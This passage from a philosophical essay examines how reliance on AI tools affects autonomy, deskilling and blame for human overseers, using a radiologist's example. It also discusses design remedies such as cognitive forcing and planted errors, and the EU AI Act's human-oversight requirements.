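Danaher separately considers the objection that AI assistants undermine autonomy. He uses Raz's three conditions for autonomy, which require that a person choose for reasons he can understand, have enough good options, and be free from coercion and manipulation. An assistant's reasoning may be opaque, but its user can still understand why he defers to it. An assistant can also make an overwhelming range of options manageable. Danaher is more worried about manipulation, because companies with their own interests build most assistants and can keep adjusting what each user sees. But someone could be manipulated while his abilities are fully intact, so this worry is not about reliance wearing them down.

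He allows that deference could become a serious problem if it became completely automatic in the user's mind. On the erosion account, people will drift toward this. If the habit of deferring also weakens the user's ability to reconsider it, his original good reasons for deferring don't protect him for long.

Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, distinguishes trade skills, such as basket-weaving or coding, from core human capacities, which include thinking, caring for others, creating things and exercising willpower. Trade skills have always come and gone, and losing one may free people to learn another. In her view, losing a core capacity is always a cause for worry, because using these capacities well is part of human flourishing. Climbing Everest is an achievement because of the abilities it takes, so someone who reaches the summit by helicopter has not achieved the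 same thing.

Ferdman draws on the philosopher Shannon Vallor's work on moral deskilling. Vallor calls the abilities at stake the "arts of personhood", which include practical reasoning, honesty and respect for others. If moral judgement is a skill learned through practice, someone like Gary, who looks up every moral question in an app, could become worse at it, just as Ben becomes worse at reading X-rays. Gary's loss would affect far more of his life.

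Ferdman adds that people learn to value a capacity by developing it, usually with the help of a mentor and a community that values it too. People who never develop it may therefore not notice that anything is missing, and if there are enough of them, nobody will be left to teach the next generation. Ferdman therefore thinks individuals can't solve the problem through willpower alone. If she is right, asking people whether they are satisfied with their assistants would be a poor way to detect a loss of capacity.

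The distinction is useful, but most of the evidence concerns trade skills, such as spotting an adenoma. A doctor who gets worse at that can still weigh evidence when she buys a house. Liu's finding about skipped problems is more relevant to the core capacities, since Ferdman counts perseverance among them, but giving up on a fraction problem that doesn't matter is weak evidence of a declining will. Flourishing is also broader than self-governance, so someone with no creative ability may flourish less and still direct her life by her own judgements and values.

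A narrower argument doesn't depend on the damage spreading. To supervise a machine, a person sometimes needs the same trade skill that the machine replaced. Ben uses his ability to read X-rays to diagnose patients, but he would also need it to judge whether he should keep relying on the software. He chose to rely on the software, but if he loses that ability, he can no longer tell by looking at images whether that is still a good choice.

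This explains why the calculator seems harmless. A shopkeeper who has forgotten long division can check a suspicious result with a second calculator or a rough estimate. Ben may have alternatives too, such as a colleague who still reads images or an independent audit that he understands. So losing a skill reduces his self-governance only if he has no other good way to judge the machine and change course. The loss would also affect only his work, unless reliance damages his judgement more generally.

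### Handing over every decision

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, takes the erosion account much further. He imagines an AI that is far more intelligent than people and acts in humanity's best interests. Its judgment about which job to take, whom to date and how to vote is better than theirs, so people who decide for themselves get worse results. People gradually stop deciding, institutions come to prefer the AI's decisions, and skills such as critical thinking and caring for others decline. Krook compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't make them in their own interest. He calls this loss of autonomy an existential risk, even though nobody dies and the AI never turns against anyone.

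The argument's strength is that it does not depend on errors, malice or foolish choices. Each person has a good reason to hand over each decision, and the loss comes from their combined effect. A better or more benevolent AI would not prevent the loss and might speed it up.

Krook assumes that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy. He defends this with the example of the "happy slave", whose apparent contentment would not justify slavery. But a slave can't leave, whereas someone who lets an AI assistant choose his dinner can cook something else tomorrow. The comparison is much more convincing for a person who can no longer refuse the AI's decisions than for one who finds them convenient.

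Krook also says that it would become illogical for people to make decisions that turn out worse than an AI's. This is true only if the result is all that matters, and Raz's independence condition allows for choices, such as whom to marry, in which deciding for oneself also matters. People would have a reason to keep making such choices even when an AI would choose better, and this would give them some practice at deciding.

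The conservatorship comparison also reverses the usual order of events. A guardian normally takes over because a person already lacks the ability to decide, whereas Krook's argument requires that people lose the ability because something else decides for them. The experiments with programmers and students support a limited version of this claim for particular skills, but they come nowhere near showing that people lose the ability to run their own lives.

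The future Krook describes involves two different losses. If an AI decides whom Gary marries, Gary gives up that decision immediately, even if his judgement is still good. His judgement erodes later, which makes the arrangement hard to reverse because he may have forgotten how to choose for himself by the time he wants to.

### What people do with the effort they save

The mathematician Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that civilization advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. He compared thought to cavalry charges, which a general must save for decisive moments. On this view, a machine that takes over routine work leaves people with more attention for important decisions.

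In a published letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to the Polish doctors, calling the change "skill reallocation". A doctor with reliable AI might spend less effort scanning each frame for growths, and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about the growths she finds. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

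Reliance might even strengthen self-governance. Danaher cites research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir suggesting that people who are short of money or time concentrate on the shortage and have less attention and self-control for anything else. An assistant that handled their bills could free some of that attention for planning their lives. Someone who gets worse at bookkeeping but better at planning has probably gained more agency than he lost.

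But saved effort doesn't always go into something better. Carr replies to Whitehead that people who rely on machines may lose the ability to think the important thoughts they were saving themselves for. Danaher adds research by Clifford Nass suggesting that people surrounded by distractions become worse at concentrating when they need to. A new ability must also be relevant to the lost one to make up for it. If Ben learns the cello, his life may be richer, but he will be no better at telling whether his software is failing.

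None of the experiments described here measured what people did with the effort they saved. To test the erosion account properly, researchers would have to randomly assign professionals to work with or without AI for several years and periodically examine them without it. A third group could use AI but practice regularly without it. Doctors would have lost a skill if they needed months of retraining to recover their detection rates, but would have changed only their habits if the rates recovered as soon as someone told them to concentrate.

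The researchers would also need to test abilities closer to self-governance. They could secretly make the AI worse and see who noticed and stopped relying on it, or give people unfamiliar problems and see how long they persisted. They could also ask people to choose between options that reflect different values, then see whether they could explain their choices and revise them in response to new facts. If the AI group became worse than the others only at finding growths, its members would have lost a professional skill. If they also became worse at noticing when to stop relying on the AI, they would have lost some of their ability to govern their own reliance, even if their patients had done well throughout.

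## What follows for blame, design and law?

Suppose that in Ben's second year the software misses a tumour and he signs the draft unread. The patient finds out eight months later and asks who was at fault. The hospital must decide whether to discipline Ben, redesign his job or take radiologists out of the process, and lawmakers must decide what to require of hospitals. Each decision depends partly on what was wrong with signing drafts unread.

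### Negligence

On the risk-based account, Ben is at fault if he was negligent, meaning he took less care than the situation called for. Jovchevski and colleagues make this criticism of operators who follow a machine without looking at the evidence available to them. Such an operator intends no harm, but he should have known better, given his role and what he could easily have found out, and he exposed other people to an avoidable risk.

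The checking rule can be used to decide how much care was enough, and it resembles a well-known test in American law. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if he skips a precaution whose burden is less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. On the earlier figures, Ben was negligent if the software gets 2 percent of drafts wrong but not if it gets 0.2 percent wrong, although the patient has the same tumour in both cases. In the second case she might still deserve compensation from the hospital or the supplier, but not because Ben did anything wrong.

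At an error rate of 2 percent, Ben took an unjustified risk with every draft he signed, including the 980 or so that were correct. Missing the tumour did not make him more negligent. A hospital that disciplines radiologists only after a missed tumour is therefore punishing some of them for bad luck and letting equally careless colleagues off.

### Answering for what one does not control

The conceptual account makes Ben harder to blame. If his complacency cost him control over whether his reports were accurate, it is unclear how he can answer for an inaccurate one. Ana has more control, so she would have more to answer for if she missed a tumour, and complacency would become an excuse.

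Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an overseer is morally responsible for preventing a harm if and only if he has the power to make a difference, knows enough about the situation, and has enough self-control (Fischer and Ravizza's "guidance control") to choose an action and carry it out. Ben had the power to reject the draft and could have made himself open the image, but he didn't know about the tumour because he hadn't looked. If that ignorance excuses him, overseers can escape responsibility by never looking.

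The usual reply traces responsibility back to an earlier time. Ben may be responsible for the missed tumour because he let himself become complacent, much as a drunk driver is responsible because he chose to drink. This works only if Ben once had control over whether he kept checking and could roughly foresee what might happen if he stopped.

Ben the planner meets both conditions, since he made a decision on a known date after comparing the software's mistakes with his own. He has to answer for the result, though he may be able to justify it. Ben the drifter is a harder case because he never decided to stop, and skipping one more draft on any particular day made almost no difference. If tracing requires a moment of choice, the careless drifter is blamed less than the careful planner.

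But the drifter could have opened the image a few seconds before he signed the report, so we don't have to go back months to find something he controlled. Although he had no control over whether the report was accurate, he could choose whether to look, and he knew that looking was his job. A defender of the conceptual account can therefore blame him for giving up control that he could have taken back at any time.

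This answer doesn't cover people who can't keep their attention on a task just by deciding to. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. In their view, the dullness deprives the supervisor of self-control. He had self-control when he accepted the job, but he may not have known what the job would do to his attention, and the company that designed it should have known.

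On the erosion account, the same difficulty arises over a longer period. If ten years of signing have left Ben unable to recognize the tumour, opening the image would not have helped. We would have to blame him for thousands of small failures to practise, none of which did any noticeable harm. The hospital had a better chance than Ben of foreseeing the problem, because it could have tested its radiologists without the software every year.

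Blame is hardest to establish in criminal law. In a 2023 article, the legal scholar Antonio Coco discusses what automation bias and complacency mean for individual criminal responsibility for war crimes. Jovchevski and colleagues cite it when discussing the moral significance of negligence. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. An operator who approves a strike on civilians because he didn't check the target may have had neither. Tracing his responsibility back to an earlier decision to stop checking doesn't establish them, because that wasn't a decision to attack civilians.

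### When the overseer could not have checked

So far Ben could have opened the image. Suppose instead that a careful reading takes four minutes and the hospital gives him 200 drafts in an eight-hour shift. He can read at most 120 of them, so he must sign 80 unread or leave patients waiting. He can be held responsible for which drafts he reads and for whether he warns his managers, but not for the fact that 80 go unread.

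The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes real cases of this kind in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One is Robodebt, an Australian system that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review because managers set volume targets. Another is a Polish algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could overrule it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overruling.

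Reports suggest that Israeli analysts in Gaza often gave minimal scrutiny to targets proposed by an AI system called Lavender before approving them, sometimes after only a few seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts did not have enough time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias, which puts the blame on whoever decided how analysts would use it.

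The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the human operator similarly absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, warn that a faulty system may stay in use as a result. They sort the ways human oversight can fail into five groups: faults in the machine, in the workflow, in the interface between person and machine, in the person, and in outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws. Automation bias and fatigue are faults in the person, and an investigator who looks only at that group will miss faults in the other four.

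Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false match by facial recognition software. The three companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) thinks the investigators could have been more thorough but holds the chief and the companies more responsible. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. At that error rate, the department could expect false matches every week, however careful its investigators were.

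Sometimes both the operator and the organization are at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, American investigators found that the distraction had impaired her ability to act in time and that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers kept watch. She chose to watch the show, but Uber had given her a job in which inattention was predictable, so her share of the blame doesn't reduce the company's.

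Giving the person more to do can make blame harder to assign. Chiodo and colleagues compare several ways a driver might use route-planning software. If the software proposes a single route, the driver can only accept or reject it. A driver who uses the software to plan the route step by step has more influence and can better understand the result, but it becomes harder to say who is responsible for which part. Similarly, a radiologist who works through each image with the software would have more control than Ben, but a court might find it harder to decide who was responsible for a missed tumour.

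When it is unclear who must answer for a decision, everyone involved may come to feel that somebody else does. In *The perfect technological storm*, Kaas (2024) uses the term "moral complacency" for abdicating responsibility for what one decides and does with AI. Kaas argues that people are vulnerable to it because AI systems are opaque, people trust them too much, and it is hard to assign responsibility for what the systems do. Moral complacency differs from a complacent disposition. A radiologist who compares every draft with its image could still tell a patient that the computer made the decision, and Ben the planner accepts that he must answer for his policy even though he signs drafts unread.

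### Judgement owed to other people

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that in decisions with grave consequences, overseers have a duty to the people affected to exercise their own judgement. This duty is a further reason to check automated output, separate from accuracy and the overseer's autonomy.

The argument starts from a debate about autonomous weapons. Some critics hold that people must recognize the worth of human life even in war. They argue that a machine can't do this, so letting one decide whom to kill shows a lack of concern for the people who may die. Armies can keep a person in the process to avoid this, but it only helps if that person actually considers each case.

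Jovchevski and colleagues conclude that an overseer must be able to justify his action with reasons specific to the case. If he defers to the machine despite contrary evidence, he can say only that the machine is usually right, which they consider insufficient when someone's fundamental interests are at stake. They find an error that results from such deference more troubling than the same error by a machine with explicit authority to decide. Their argument is mainly about people like Carl, who saw evidence against the software's answer, but they say it also applies to some extent to people who never looked.

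This duty is separate from both the risk to patients and Ben's control over his reports. If the software became perfect, the risk would disappear, but Ben would still not be exercising judgement on his patients' behalf. If every patient agreed to let him sign drafts unread, he would presumably no longer owe them his judgement, but he would have no more control over his reports than before.

The duty is more plausible for some decisions than for others. A defendant who faces prison may want a person to consider her circumstances, whereas a patient with a sore wrist mostly wants to know whether it is broken. Doctors rely on blood tests without disrespecting their patients, although often their only justification for a result is that the laboratory is reliable. And if Ben were more likely than the software to miss a tumour, a patient could reasonably feel that he would show more concern for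 her by leaving the image to it.

Even then, Ben's signature leads patients to believe that a radiologist has read their images. This misleads them even when the report is right. If Ben still read nothing, the hospital could end the deception by stating on each report that software wrote it and nobody checked it. Patients who wanted a person's judgement could then ask for it.

### Removing the person or making him think

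On the risk-based account, a hospital should keep a human overseer only if he prevents more harm than he causes, including the cost of his time. Suppose the software gets 2 percent of drafts wrong, and a radiologist catches a tenth of the errors but wrongly overrules 1 percent of the correct drafts. About 2.8 percent of the final reports will be wrong, rather than 2 percent, so the hospital would do better without him. Even if a change to his work raised his catch rate to 60 percent, he would be worth keeping only if he wrongly overruled fewer than about 12 in 1,000 correct drafts.

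Human overseers sometimes make results worse. Green reviews evidence that American judges often overrule software when it recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. But staff at a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of their software's errors. A hospital would therefore have to measure how its own radiologists perform.

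Defenders of the conceptual account can accept removing the person. If the hospital stops asking Ben to sign, he gives up no more self-governance than the train passenger does. They should object most to keeping him formally in charge of reports whose accuracy he doesn't control. They can accept either remedy, provided that he stops signing or starts exercising control.

The second remedy usually involves adding friction, features that slow people down and make them think about the machine's answer. The most direct kind, *cognitive forcing*, makes people spend some time on a case before they can give a final answer, or hides the machine's answer until they have recorded their own. According to Sterz and colleagues, making people think first seems to partly counter the influence of the machine's suggestion, but people are less willing to accept the system. Ibrahim and colleagues note that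 people who dislike effortful thinking also tend to over-rely more, so those who most need the extra time may resent it most.

Cognitive forcing takes time by design. If radiologists must read every image before they see the draft, the hospital loses most of the time savings it bought the software for. It may also lose some accuracy, because people who have committed to an answer may reject good advice, as the pathologists who estimated tumour cells often did.

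Recording an independent answer is most useful when the person and the machine make different mistakes. Suppose Ben and the software each get 20 out of 1,000 fracture images wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 39 images and both be wrong on fewer than one. If a colleague settles the disagreements and gets 90 percent of them right, only about 4 errors remain. At the earlier prices, the extra readings cost a little over 5,000 units and prevent about 16,000 units of harm. A person who is no more accurate than the machine can therefore still be well worth keeping, as long as he records his answer before seeing the machine's.

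*Reflection machines* ask users questions about another system's answer. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a version for medical software that asks why the software gave a recommendation, what else could explain the findings, and whether anything about the patient is unusual. They cite early research suggesting that such prompts can strengthen users' critical thinking. But answering takes time that some operators don't have, and people may learn to type whatever dismisses the questions. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest varying the questions and responding to the content of each answer. This could make empty answers harder to give, though it would also make the system slower to use.

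*Defeaters* are built-in warnings that a system's answer may be wrong. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data or the method, for instance by reporting that an image is blurred. A rebutting defeater supplies evidence against the answer itself, such as laboratory results that fit a different diagnosis. Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias, but warn that too many could overload people or teach them to ignore the warnings.

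Good defeaters could save a lot of effort. Suppose that the software makes 20 errors in 1,000 drafts, and that defeaters flag 50 drafts, including 14 of the faulty ones. A radiologist who checks only those 50 and catches 60 percent of the errors in them prevents about 8,400 units of harm. The checking takes effort equivalent to 250 units, so the net benefit is 8,150, compared with 7,000 if he checked all 1,000 drafts. But he will never find the 6 errors that the defeaters missed, because he assumes that a draft without a flag is sound. He has become complacent about the defeaters instead of the drafts, and whoever designed them decides which faults he can respond to.

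More information can also make people trust a wrong answer. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients, sometimes with recommendations from software. When a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation, the clinicians' choices became less accurate. Friction has to give people a reason to doubt the machine, but a simple explanation may make them trust it more.

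A more demanding approach is to plant errors. Some airports use software that inserts images of fictional weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags and tells screeners at once whether they have spotted them. A hospital could do the same with faulty drafts, as long as none of them reached a patient. If the software made 2 real errors in 1,000 drafts and the hospital added 20 faulty drafts, about 1 in 46 of the drafts Ben saw would be faulty, instead of 1 in 500. The hospital would also find out how many errors he catches, which it could not learn from a year without errors.

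The accounts differ over whether planting errors would be worthwhile. On the risk-based account, checks are not worth making at an error rate of 0.2 percent, so the hospital would have no good reason to pay to keep Ben alert. On the conceptual account, the planted errors would make him ready to intervene, so he would regain some control over his reports. On the erosion account, they would give him practice he might need later to judge whether the software was still reliable.

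### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article defines as the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

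The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national lawmakers can waive this for police and border control if they consider it disproportionate. The second check adds much less if it isn't independent. If each person independently catches 60 percent of false matches, together they will catch 84 percent, but if the second trusts the first, they may catch little more than 60 percent.

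As of December 2026, none of these requirements applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems in areas such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product-safety law. The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of the second group, so Ben's software would probably fall under the later date. If the supplier put it on the market before then, the Act would cover it only after a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The amendment also relaxed a duty to train staff, so organizations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure it.

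Under Article 14, human oversight should aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, through measures proportionate to those risks. This fits the risk-based account, and Sterz and colleagues also take risk reduction to be the article's main objective. The mention of fundamental rights may leave room for a duty to exercise judgement on behalf of the people affected. But the article doesn't require overseers to practice without the machine or list their self-governance among its aims. Their power to reject an answer or stop the system serves to protect other people.

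This is a problem when the machine is better than its overseer. If most of the drafts a radiologist overruled were correct, human oversight of each draft would increase the risks that Article 14 aims to reduce, yet the supplier must still make such oversight possible. The requirement makes more sense if oversight can mean testing samples and withdrawing faulty software, as Ben the planner does. The article seems to allow this, since it requires measures that suit the context.

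The awareness requirement may have limited effect, because awareness may not change behavior. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the requirement is difficult to enforce and that, by focusing on providers, it neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A provider could perhaps comply by displaying a warning, even if Ben read it once and forgot it.

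Such a warning could even make Ben easier to blame. Tracing requires that he could have foreseen what would happen when he stopped checking, and the hospital could cite the warning as proof. If the hospital also gave him 200 drafts a shift, the warning would protect the hospital without helping him or his patients.

Other rules are easier to satisfy with a rubber stamp. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Green examined 41 policies from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms and found that 20 restrict solely automated decisions in this way. Because the right belongs to the person affected, it fits the idea that she is owed someone's judgement better than it fits a concern for the overseer's agency. But a government body can get around the restriction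 by having an employee approve whatever the algorithm recommends.

To close this gap, some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But agreement is a poor measure, because in the year without errors Ana and Ben both agreed with every draft, although only Ana was prepared to disagree. A rule that required some disagreement would push both of them to overrule correct drafts. An auditor could learn more by planting errors in the drafts or recording how often Ana and Ben open the images.

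The EDPS instead defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. This definition is based on risk. If we apply it to actual results, Ana's oversight in the error-free year was not meaningful, because she had nothing to improve. It would count only if we asked what she would have improved had the software failed. The EDPS's practical advice is still useful on any of the accounts. It recommends giving overseers enough time, protecting them from punishment for overruling the machine, and showing them examples of its failures during training. It also recommends treating a system as automated by default wherever people rely heavily on its recommendations.

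Green argues that rules on human oversight can do harm even when organizations follow them. People are generally bad at overseeing algorithms, but the rules give the impression that a flawed algorithm is safe to use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. The court worried about the program's errors and biases, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. Green replies that if the court would have rejected COMPAS without human oversight, it had little evidence for allowing it with oversight.

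Green would require government agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, show evidence that any human oversight works, and obtain approval after a public review. The demand for evidence fits the risk-based account, and defenders of the conceptual account can also support it, because an overseer who can't detect errors has no control worth preserving. But the proposal would protect an overseer's skills only if the agency also had to show that he could still judge the algorithm several years later.

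### Recommendations for better and worse machines

How much the accounts differ in practice depends on how good the machine is. In the table, a machine is "better" than its overseer if it makes fewer serious errors at the task. The recommendations set aside any duty the overseer has to other people to exercise judgement.

| Machine compared with its overseer | Risk-based account | Conceptual account | Erosion account |
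|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Let the person decide, and use the machine only if its advice prevents more errors than it causes. | Let the person decide, and have him treat the machine's answer as evidence. | Have the person do most of the work unaided, so that he stays better than the machine. |
| Equal | Get independent answers from both where errors are costly. Elsewhere, use whichever is cheaper. | Keep the person ready to intervene, since this need not reduce accuracy. | Alternate between aided and unaided work. |
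| Better | Check only where a check prevents more harm than it causes. Otherwise, remove the person. | Have the person review his reliance and keep decisions about values, or stop asking him to sign. | Let the machine do the work, but maintain the skills that people need to judge it. |
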